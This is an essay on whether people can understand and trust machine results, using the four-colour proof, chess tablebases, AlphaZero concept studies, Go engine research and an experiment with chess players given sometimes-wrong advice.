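The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his reasoning. Traditional proofs convince people, can be written out in a formal language, and can be surveyed, which means a person can go through them and see that they work. Tymoczko granted that the four-colour proof has the first two properties. But nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime,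 and mathematicians accept it only because they trust the machine. That trust depends on "a complex set of empirical factors", such as whether the hardware works. Tymoczko concluded that the computer run was an experiment, that the theorem was the first one mathematicians knew partly from experience, and that they now needed a concept of proof that allows for experimental error.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that if a good mathematician writes a proof too complex for a colleague to follow, it isn't a proof in some new sense of the word, and neither is a computer's proof that nobody can follow. The worry that it may contain a mistake is about whether the proof is correct. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar view, that whether something is a proof is a separate question from whether people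 can recognise it as one.

Other critics doubted that the reliance on experience was new. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation has an empirical side even when a person does it, since someone who adds a long column of figures also trusts that they made no slip. Appel recalled that at an early presentation, listeners over about 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while younger ones could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct. The hand calculations did contain an error, which Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found in the 1980s while checking some of the details. Appel and Haken were able to repair it.

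Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, also denies that accepting help from machines makes mathematics empirical. Extensive calculations suggest that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is true, but no mathematician takes them as a proof. The four-colour computation is different because it covers every case rather than a sample.

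Teller's reply seems right about the word "proof", but it leaves open how anyone knows the theorem is true. The logician Dag Prawitz probably gives the best answer. He agrees with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem partly from experience, but he thinks a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. On this view, relying on a machine changes the source of a mathematician's confidence without necessarily reducing it, whereas Tymoczko had linked the two.

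The computer's help also did little to explain why the four-colour theorem is true. Robin Thomas, who helped produce a shorter proof in the 1990s that still needs a computer, describes the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. But proofs with long lists of cases existed before computers. Edward Swart argued in 1980 that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, then neither does any other proof that goes through every case, even one with few enough cases to check in one's head.

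### Opaque processes and checkable results

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so study can remove it. In 2009 he added the stronger notion of essential opacity, which applies when a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those steps. The four-colour computation is essentially opaque to humans because, although each step is simple, there are too many to go through in one lifetime. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because a person can read any number in the network and still have no idea what it contributes.

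A result can be easy to check even when the process that produced it is opaque. A grandmaster can't follow the search an engine used to find a mate in three, but she doesn't need to, because she can check the 900 lines that prove it.

In a 2023 article, Eamon Duede uses an old distinction to explain why scientists get good results from models whose opacity troubles philosophers. The context of discovery concerns how someone came upon an idea, and the context of justification concerns what supports it. In one of his cases, from knot theory, researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, one of its properties, from a set of geometric measurements. The network's success suggested that the signature was connected to the measurements, and the researchers then found that only three of them mattered much. Mathematicians guessed at a formula, found counterexamples, corrected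 it and proved the new version by ordinary means. The network's opacity doesn't weaken the theorem, because no step of the proof uses the network.

If the mathematicians had simply announced the pattern and cited the network's accuracy, the network would have been part of the justification, and readers would have needed reasons to trust it. Duede argued in an earlier article that scientists can't base this trust entirely on the ways they come to trust instruments or human experts, because a network resembles both but isn't quite either. That is a fair reason not to apply Goldman's list to networks unchanged. Goldman's point about track records seems the safest to keep, because it doesn't require a view about what sort of thing produced the answers.

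Chess players use engines in both ways. If an engine shows a grandmaster a sacrifice she would never have considered, and she then works out why it wins, she has used the engine for discovery. If she retreats her bishop because the engine evaluates the move at +0.4, the engine is her justification. Sadler's method, described earlier, falls somewhere between the two, because he finds his own reason for a move but his evidence for that reason comes from games that engines played. Duede's distinction therefore helps most where people have an independent test, such as a proof or an experiment.

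### Can a truth have no explanation?

There may be no reason why some of the engine's moves are good, although the discussion so far has assumed that there is one and that the grandmaster doesn't know it.

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, wondered in an online discussion whether some achievements are impossible for any human mind to follow. He offered chess as evidence against the idea. AlphaZero's games look alien, but people can see what the program is doing because it is still playing chess. Gwern Branwen, an essayist known for his writing on AI, replied with the example of tablebases, whose results are exact. He argued that when a tablebase plays out a forced mate in 50 moves, most of what people think they understand is an illusion. The moves are right because of the whole tree of possible continuations, and there is no simpler reason. On this view, the moves are brute facts,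 and asking why they work is like asking why the billionth digit of π is what it is.

A very small tablebase shows where he is probably right. With a king and a rook against a lone king, there are at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways to place the pieces. A program starts from the checkmates and works backwards to every other position. Beginners learn a short explanation of why White wins. The rook confines the black king to a rectangle, and the white king helps to shrink it. The slowest win takes 16 moves, but nobody has an explanation of that kind for why it takes 16 rather than 15, so one has to look at the table.

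So a single table can contain facts with reasons and facts that appear to have none. In endings with more pieces, even the result may appear to have no reason, if moving one piece by a square turns a win into a draw and no pattern predicts which squares matter.

It is hard to be sure that such a pattern doesn't exist. Another participant objected to Gwern that there may be an elegant way to see these endings, and that no program is yet good enough at teaching to write the textbook. Even the digits of π turned out to have an unexpected shortcut. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a formula that gives a digit of π in base 16 without calculating the ones before it. (The formula makes the digit quicker to find, but still doesn't say why it should be that one.)

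Manheim answered that exhaustive search is different from intelligence. A tablebase contains every position, and a machine that builds one has not understood anything that people missed. Exhaustive search also stops working in larger domains. Nobody can list all possible viruses or molecular machines, so a system that designs one must rely on something more general. If Manheim is right, brute facts of this kind would be common in small endgames, but scientific results from AI systems would seldom depend on them.

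His reply is sound but incomplete, because something can be more general than a list and still be impossible to explain to a person. Leela's network plays strongly without looking ahead, so it must have picked up regularities in chess. Some of them may consist of thousands of faint tendencies that matter only in combination. Such a regularity is not a brute fact, since it applies to many positions, but no player could hold it in mind. Gwern made the related suggestion that if another program can predict or compress what looks like noise to people, it isn't just noise. Such a test could show that an engine's judgement rests on real structure without giving anyone the reason for it.

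The physicist David Deutsch seems at first to contradict Gwern. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything that can be explained. Human brains are slow and have limited memory, but pens, paper and computers can make up for both. Deutsch therefore expects that an AI system could think faster than a person but could not have an explanation that people were incapable of understanding.

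Deutsch's claim is about things that have explanations, while Gwern's is that some truths have none, so both can be correct. They would conflict only if Deutsch also held that every truth has an explanation. In one sense a tablebase win does have one, because the rules of chess and the method of working back from checkmate account for every entry in the table. But that account is the same for wins and draws, so it would not help a player tell them apart. It therefore doesn't refute Gwern's claim, which is about the particular position.

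Leela's network raises the possibility that a regularity can be real but too intricate for a person to grasp, which conflicts more directly with Deutsch's view. He could answer that people would grasp it in time, with better concepts and tools. This is a conjecture, and it does not follow from the fact that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation. Someone could work through the network's arithmetic by hand, arrive at the right move and understand no more chess than before.

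Even if Deutsch is right, his claim sets no limit on how long understanding may take. Someone reading one step a second for eight hours a day would need about 950 years to read an explanation with ten billion steps. A grandmaster has a few hours for all of her moves in a tournament game.

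## What the record of chess and Go shows

Players can learn from an engine's move even if nobody has explained it. Chess and Go players have done so for decades, and their game records show how their play has changed.

### Patterns with and without reasons

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games or advice. DeepMind, the company that built it, released ten of its games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. DeepMind also invited Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Woman International Master, to study AlphaZero's play. Their book *Game Changer* (2019) sorts their findings into themes.

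One theme is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts on the edge of the board. Players used to learn that they should fight for the centre first, and that early pawn moves on the edge were slow and weakening. AlphaZero often pushed its pawn as far as h6, close to Black's castled king, and left it there. Sadler and Regan explained that the pawn guards g7, one of the king's few exits, so a rook that reaches Black's back rank may give checkmate even twenty moves later. A reader can test this explanation by taking the pawn off the board and seeing whether the king escapes. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociologist's study of professional chess, reports that grandmasters adopted the strategy almost at once.

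Other themes are closer to labels. AlphaZero often gave up pawns to make its remaining pieces more active. The word "activity" says what it got in return, but not how much activity is worth a pawn in a given position. A player who knows only the label can't tell a sound sacrifice from one that just loses a pawn. The first ten games that DeepMind released were also all wins for AlphaZero, so readers had no failed sacrifices to compare. (DeepMind researchers later took concepts from the network itself and tested grandmasters on them.)

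A label can still help someone find moves. Peter Heine Nielsen, Magnus Carlsen's second, said the team had found a new idea by thinking about what AlphaZero liked. Sadler told The Gradient that he had never seen AlphaZero play anything like it, so the team had done more than copy, although we can't tell from the story how good the idea was. Sadler was less impressed by DecodeChess, a program that turns Stockfish's output into sentences. He found that it mixed one very good insight with about fifty irrelevant ones. A grandmaster can pick out the good one, but a weaker player, who needs the explanation more, may not be able to.

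The most famous machine move in Go is an even clearer case of experts describing a move without explaining it. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players place stones on a grid and compete to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid such a move because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. One commentator said he thought it was a mistake, and Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, called it beautiful and said it was not a human move.

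DeepMind then gave a partial account of how AlphaGo had chosen move 37. One of the program's networks, trained to predict human moves, had put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000, but the search selected the move anyway. A player can learn from this faithful explanation how surprising the move was, but not why it was good. Commentators pointed out how the stone later helped AlphaGo's other groups, but only after watching the program win. The win by itself is weak evidence that move 37 was good, because AlphaGo played about a hundred other moves in that game.

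Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own. AlphaGo answered it badly and lost, and its estimate of its chances did not fall until several moves after the mistake. A viewer who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strangest moves were its deepest would have misjudged the moves it played after Lee's.

Chess broadcasts show how experts explain moves when an engine's evaluation is available. Anicker studied 271 hours of commentary on 11 world championship and qualifying events between 2013 and 2024. In 2013 the commentators worked without an engine, and they sometimes misjudged positions that any viewer could check on a laptop. Since 2014, broadcasters have displayed a bar that shows how far the engine favours one side, but they hide the engine's moves. Commentators usually start from the bar, and they withdraw or soften an opinion as soon as the bar moves against it.

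Chess commentators now see the engine's evaluation on an on-screen bar before they explain it. Their explanations may well be true, but a skilled commentator could probably find reasons for a wrong number too. No broadcaster seems to have tested this by showing one.

Tournament games incidentally test whether players understand the engine moves they have memorised. Players learn long sequences of these moves before a game and play as well as the engine while the sequence lasts. A commentator at the 2024 world championship described a terrible "disconnect" between this preparation and the player's own understanding. When an opponent leaves the memorised line, even with an inferior move, the player has to know what the earlier moves were for. Anicker writes that players often go wrong soon afterwards.

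### Endings where the answer is certain

In an endgame with few pieces, a tablebase can settle who is right. To build one, a program lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces with each side to move. It marks the positions in which Black is checkmated, then works backwards. If it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position marked as lost for Black, White wins. If it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a position marked as won for White, Black loses. The program repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark. It finds Black's wins in the same way, and any positions left unmarked are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program must build the smaller tables first.

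For example, suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, and Black's king is on b8. If it is White's turn, the rook gives checkmate on h8, so the program marks this position as a win in one move. If Black's king is instead on a8 and it is Black's turn, the king can only move to b8, because White's king guards a7 and b7. That leads to the position already marked, so the program marks this one as lost for Black. Each mark also records how many moves remain. The results are exact because none of this relies on an evaluation.

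These tables have overturned a few accepted verdicts. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a knight, with its king beside it near a corner, seemed to hold a draw against two bishops. Chess players accepted this for more than a century. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table for the ending and found that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight. The side with the bishops can drive the defenders out of the corner, but they may then set up the same defence in another one, and preventing this takes many moves. Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so some of these wins are too long to count. The grandmaster Karsten Müller, an endgame specialist, says that the verdict on a major position of this kind very seldom changes.

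The experts who endorsed the old verdict were hardly independent of one another, since they had learned it from the same books. They had also tested it mainly against human opponents, who didn't know how to break the defence.

Besides correcting a verdict, a tablebase can measure how well somebody plays an ending, because it gives the exact number of moves lost through each error. In the late 1970s Thompson offered the American grandmaster Walter Browne a chance to win with a queen against a rook, which textbooks describe as a win for the queen. Thompson's program defended using a tablebase. Browne was allowed 50 moves, and perfect play from the starting position would win the rook within 31.

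The program often moved its rook far from its king, against the advice in the books, and Browne could not find a way to win. He studied the ending for a few weeks and tried again from another position that was 31 moves from a win. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed. His errors against a perfect defender had added 19 moves to the win.

Browne knew for certain that his position was won and knew the standard explanation of how to win it. That explanation was good enough against people, but his first attempt showed that it was not good enough against perfect defence. His second attempt showed that an expert can improve at an ending by studying it, though two games are too few to tell how much of his improvement came from study.

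John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about composed endgames, faced a harder task with the ending of two bishops against a knight. In a 1980s experiment, which he reported in "Expert against Oracle", he studied the ending using Thompson's database, which gave the result and the best moves for any position. The database did not explain the moves, so Roycroft had to find the general ideas himself, and his mastery of the ending remained incomplete.

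One expert's difficulty may show only that a database is a poor way to learn the ending, not that the ending has no explanation people can use. Whether some moves are brute facts is still disputed. The grandmaster John Nunn had more success with other endings. In the 1990s he used tablebases to write several books of endgame advice, with typical manoeuvres and rules that players could remember. He chose instructive positions and could leave out those where he found no pattern.

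The longest wins are far beyond anything in such books. Most of the lengths below count the moves until a capture or another change leads to a simpler won ending, which may still be some way from checkmate. The record for six pieces is 243 moves. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a 517-move win with seven pieces in 2006, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, and in 2012 another set of tables showed a forced checkmate in 549. For endings with eight pieces and no pawns, Bourzutschky's longest win takes 584 moves. People who had noticed that each extra piece roughly doubled the record had expected about a thousand, according to *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on Chess.com.

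The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one of the long six-piece wins and wrote that a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before. That must be an exaggeration, because a beginner would soon lose a piece. But knowing that White is winning doesn't help much if a player can't tell after 200 moves whether White has made progress. Looking up the answer, however, takes no skill. Lichess' *Op1* announces that a large part of the eight-piece tables, 63 tebibytes of data, is now available through the site's analysis board and mobile app.

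### How far a winning record can be trusted

Tablebases also allow people to check engines. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* discusses an endgame in which Black's only winning move is rook to a2. A strong engine with six-piece tables found this move after a minute on a modern laptop, but rated Black only slightly better. A player who relied on the engine would have played the right move but mistaken a forced win for a slight advantage.

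Most positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, and in these people trust engines mainly because they win. A top-20 player whom Anicker cites says that humans can no longer correct an engine's analysis. Trusting the engine is sensible when choosing moves, since a grandmaster who overruled Stockfish at every disagreement would lose far more than she gained. However, a high average can hide a type of position that the engine plays poorly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one position in a thousand is blocked, meaning that the pawns have locked together, and that an engine chooses correctly in half of the blocked positions and 99.9% of the others. Its overall accuracy would still be 99.85%.

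A puzzle that the Penrose Institute publicised in 2017 shows how wrong an engine's evaluation of a blocked position can be. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which by the usual count puts Black ahead by the equivalent of 29 pawns. Engines of the time evaluated the position as overwhelmingly better for Black, but White can draw. Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns have locked one another in. Only the three bishops can move, and they all stay on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light square. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another and leaving the pawns and the trapped rooks alone.

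This explanation takes a few sentences and covers every line of play without anyone searching them. It gives even a club player a good reason to overrule the engine here. A general suspicion of engines would not have helped, because it would also have led the player to reject thousands of good evaluations.

An engine's rating may not reveal such weaknesses, because it depends on the opponents the engine has played. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, and this program eventually won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attacking program. It exploited a flaw in KataGo, which misjudges the safety of large groups of stones that form a loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers,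 learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

Before anyone found this weakness, Go players had good reason to trust KataGo's judgement of looped groups, but their trust would have been misplaced. Once someone had found it, amateurs could recognise and exploit it. The mistake could have stayed hidden for years in ordinary games, because human opponents had no reason to build these loops and copies of KataGo had the same weakness.

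### Forty years of recorded moves

If experts understand engines better than they used to, their own moves might have improved. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for such an improvement in 11.6 million decisions made between 1985 and 2021. The decisions came from the games of each year's 20 highest-rated players, 20 best players under the age of 20 and 20 best over 65, and about half were made by their opponents. The researchers left out fast games and the first ten moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and compared the rest with the choices of Stockfish 16.

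The researchers expected two jumps in accuracy, one in the late 1990s, when players got strong programs and the internet at home, and another in the late 2010s, when neural engines arrived. Instead, the best players improved gradually from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, with no clear jump, while juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999. Neither group improved noticeably after the neural engines arrived, and both played worse in 2020 and 2021. Senior players improved from the mid-2010s, but their improvement began before the new engines, and there is little data on these players.

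The accuracy of the top players had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine on sale. This doesn't show that engines caused the improvement, because any two quantities that rise over several decades will correlate, and chess databases and online play spread in the same period. The absence of a second jump is also uncertain. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a shorter paper on 2.8 million decisions by elite players, reported a gain from neural engines. The larger study still claims this gain in its introduction, although its results don't show it.

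Carlsen's style changed without a visible gain in accuracy. He called AlphaZero his hero and began to sacrifice material for long-term activity. Between July 2018 and October 2020, he went 125 games without a loss. By the measures of Bilalić and colleagues, he played very well in those years, but slightly less accurately than in 2012 and 2013.

Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the pandemic or shorter thinking times may have contributed to the decline in 2020 and 2021. Anicker thinks players were deliberately choosing moves the engine rates lower, to get their opponents out of memorised lines. If so, the study counted some good practical decisions as errors. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

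The Go data look very different. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, drawn from the first 60 moves of each game. They compared the player's estimated chance of winning after the move played with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gives 51% when KataGo's gives 54% scores 97. The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and programs of similar strength became available in 2017.

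After strong programs appeared, players also left known sequences of moves earlier. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. Before the programs, novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which closed most of the gap.

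Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game is unique, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. So the players had learned something that carried over to new positions. This could be understanding or a set of habits. A player who has noticed that programs often invade a corner early can do the same in a new position without knowing why it works.

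In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied how players adopted such habits by counting standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games. Players had developed these patterns over a very long time, but the old favourites quickly went out of use after the first strong public program appeared in February 2017. One pattern that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7% of the total. The four most common patterns had made up between 8% and 13% of the total for years, but their share rose to 37% after the program appeared.

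The strongest players changed the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better able to work out why a program's suggestion is good, which the program doesn't explain. This is plausible, but the data only cover what people played, and they would look the same if top players had copied more diligently without understanding more.

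The difference between chess and Go may come mostly from timing. Chess engines had overtaken the best humans by the mid-2000s, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new generation of engines added less than 30 Elo points to a lead of several hundred. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was much weaker than professionals, so professionals gained their first superhuman program to learn from and the neural networks at the same time. Go in 2017 may therefore be best compared with chess around 2005, when the best players were improving, though slowly. The studies also measured different things. The Go researchers included the opening, where engine preparation helps most, and a wide range of professionals. Bilalić and colleagues excluded the first ten moves and studied a small elite with less room to improve.

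### Explanation or practice?

Machines can improve a player's results without explaining anything. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used the uneven spread of early chess computers to estimate their effect and found that training with the computers helped people play better. The computers served as opponents when human training partners were scarce, but they didn't expose players to typically human mistakes.

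*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) makes the strongest claim for explanation in these data. It analyzes 1.3 million decisions by Go professionals and concludes that people learned when they could observe a program's reasoning, but not when they saw only its moves. At first, professionals had little more than AlphaGo's published games. Later they could run a program at home and see its candidate moves, with estimated chances of winning and likely continuations. Players with access to such programs then improved significantly, but players without access did not. Those without access included men doing military service in Korea, whose lack of access was not their choice.

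This comparison makes it likely that access to the programs caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered. Besides seeing the program's analysis, a player at home could ask about any position, get an immediate correction, and repeat this thousands of times, none of which a few published games allow. The analysis also consisted of moves and numbers, so players had to work out the reasons themselves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson considers the theory that people learn a skill better when they can watch someone's thought process as well as the result, and doubts that it explains what happened in Go.

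To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to give comparable players the same moves and the same amount of practice, give explanations to only some of the players, and then test everyone on new positions. The historical record doesn't allow this comparison because the explanations, the practice and the stronger programs arrived together.

The record contains even less evidence about whether experts would notice an engine's mistake, because all of the move-by-move studies use an engine to decide which moves are good. Suppose a Go professional had been the first to see that KataGo was wrong about a looped group, and had played the correct move. KataGo would have given that move a lower chance of winning than its own choice, and Shin and colleagues' measure would have counted it as a mistake.

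## Experiments with chess players who receive stronger advice

In an experiment, researchers can choose which moves a player sees and then test the player on new positions. DeepMind researchers did this with four of the world's best players, using ideas taken from inside AlphaZero. A team of economists showed tournament players the answers of a much stronger human. A few amateurs played two games with advisers who might be lying.

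### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, which each layer transforms into a new list. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in these lists, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for patterns that are absent from human games, hoping to teach them to grandmasters.

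Their method represents a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the concept's score in that position. To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search, which compares many continuations and settles on one. If a concept lies behind this preference, its score should be higher along the preferred continuation than along a rejected one, at every move. (For a plan that works by preventing something, the score should be lower.)

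Many lists of weights would meet this condition. Schut and colleagues chose the one whose weights add up to the least, ignoring minus signs, because this rule tends to produce a sparse list, in which most weights are zero. The problem is also convex, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

A made-up layer with three numbers shows why the weights come out sparse. Suppose the numbers are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 after the preferred continuation and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 after the rejected one, and that the preferred score has to be higher by 1. A weight of 2 on the first number is enough, since 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1. Using the second number alone would take a weight of −10, and the third can't help because it is the same after both continuations. The smallest solution is therefore (2, 0, 0). The researchers searched two real layers of 16,384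 numbers each, and each concept had to pass the same test against several rejected continuations.

Most of the concepts the researchers found were useless for teaching, because players already knew them or they applied to only one position. To remove these, the researchers first tried to teach each concept to another network. They collected positions that fitted the concept and looked for an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of the paper, reports that this requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then trained the weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much less when they trained it instead on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games.

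They also tested each concept for novelty by feeding AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and checking which set of patterns could better reconstruct the concept's weights. If the human games did as well, they dropped the concept, which removed another 27.1%. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 survived both filters. A concept that passes the novelty test has left little trace in human games, but a grandmaster might still know it and rarely get the chance to use it.

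In one of the positions that survived, White's queen and rooks are aimed at an exposed black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black a chance to recover, but by AlphaZero's calculations it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

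### Four world champions and 52 puzzles

The four grandmasters were all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts that none of the others saw. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four positions for each concept. In the second, they saw the same positions again with the continuations that AlphaZero preferred. In the third, they tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept.

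All four did better in the third phase than in the first:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

(The journal version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points matches 7 of 16.) The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 puzzles to 24. Nobody showed them the answers to the new puzzles, so in the terms used earlier, this counts as an improvement in reproducing AlphaZero's moves.

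One puzzle arises on White's ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This detour gives Black a free pawn move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, which castles a move later. White then lets Black take the queen in exchange for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six on the usual scale, and continues developing. White comes out of this exchange better with Black's pawn on h6, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7.

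The grandmaster hadn't considered the detour worthwhile, but could justify it after seeing AlphaZero's line. A reader can test this justification by putting the pawn back on h7 and playing the same moves.

In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet move, queen to d2. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained that the queen stops a black knight from coming to e4, protects f4, and will be better placed if White later pushes a pawn to b4. The grandmaster called that push "not natural", and it would expose White's own king. The three reasons for the queen move are easy to check on the board.

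However, neither explanation would help much with the other puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, and they admit it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster still solved two of the four new puzzles for this concept, after solving none of the first four. Either the grandmaster had learned something that nobody has managed to put into words, or the new puzzles were easier.

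The preprint also discusses a concept that the grandmaster did not learn. The key moves in its puzzles were pawn moves on opposite sides of the board, g4 in one puzzle and a4 in another. A player who sees four such positions without a description has to guess what they have in common. The grandmaster may have failed because the idea is too intricate for a person, because four examples are too few, or because the weights don't correspond to a single idea.

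### What the gain might be

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, there would have been about a 3% chance of all four improving. But the journal version understates the uncertainty. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The least variable set of changes that fits those counts has a standard error of about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

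The cause of the improvement is less clear. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder. The study also had no control group. By the third phase, the grandmasters had seen AlphaZero's move differ from their natural one in 39 of 52 positions. A player who had just failed all twelve puzzles would probably start looking for strange moves even if the examples had not taught them a particular concept.

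Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They reply that players of this standard routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so the examples should affect them less than they would affect weaker players. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much less. (One of the four, Vladimir Kramnik, had also co-written the earlier paper by McGrath and colleagues, so AlphaZero's habits weren't new to him.)

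The experiment with the weaker network did include a suitable comparison, because that network also trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's positions improved the network's play in unrelated positions too, and by more than ordinary training did, so part of what it learned was general. The grandmasters never took a test on unrelated positions, so their gain may also have been partly general.

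The study also does not show whether the grandmasters could have noticed an error by AlphaZero. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and they did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move. In some puzzles, other moves were also good, or a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice. A player who recognized a mistake by AlphaZero would have lost credit for it, as in the Go studies that used KataGo as the judge. The second phase also included no deliberately bad continuations for the grandmasters to catch.

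### When the adviser is sometimes wrong

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested chess players with advice that was often wrong. In the summer of 2023, they asked 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon to judge 20 positions from real games. For each position, players chose whether White's advantage was −2.4, −0.7, +0.7 or +2.4 pawns, and an engine's evaluation determined the right answer. The task resembles deciding whether to believe an engine's evaluation of +0.4 pawns.

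Players had eight minutes to judge the first ten positions. They then received another person's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to change their own. They repeated this with the other ten positions and a different adviser. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, had judged 75% of the positions correctly. The other, a casual player without a rating, had judged 15% correctly, below the 25% expected from random guessing. To motivate the players, the researchers picked one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid $10 if it was right.

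The 54 rated players had an average rating of 1490, 845 points below the International Master. This is almost exactly the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish on the CCRL scale. The comparison is limited, since a player rated 1490 has less knowledge to draw on than Carlsen. But a quarter of the master's answers were wrong, so these players had a chance to catch errors made by someone they could hardly ever beat.

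The master's answers helped the players, but much less than they could have. Both halves of the group gained 9.6 percentage points, the stronger half rising from 41.2% right to 50.8% and the weaker half from 32.9% to 42.5%. Copying every answer from the master would have scored 75%. Bouacida and colleagues also calculated what players would have scored if they had followed an adviser only when he was likely to be more accurate than they were. The stronger players fell 22 points short of that score, and the weaker players fell 30 points short.

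Part of the reason is that the players were stubborn. The researchers told 54 of them which adviser's answers they were seeing. When these players disagreed with the master, the stronger half kept their own answer 53% of the time and the weaker half 47%. They were rightly more stubborn with the casual player, keeping their own answers in about four disagreements out of five.

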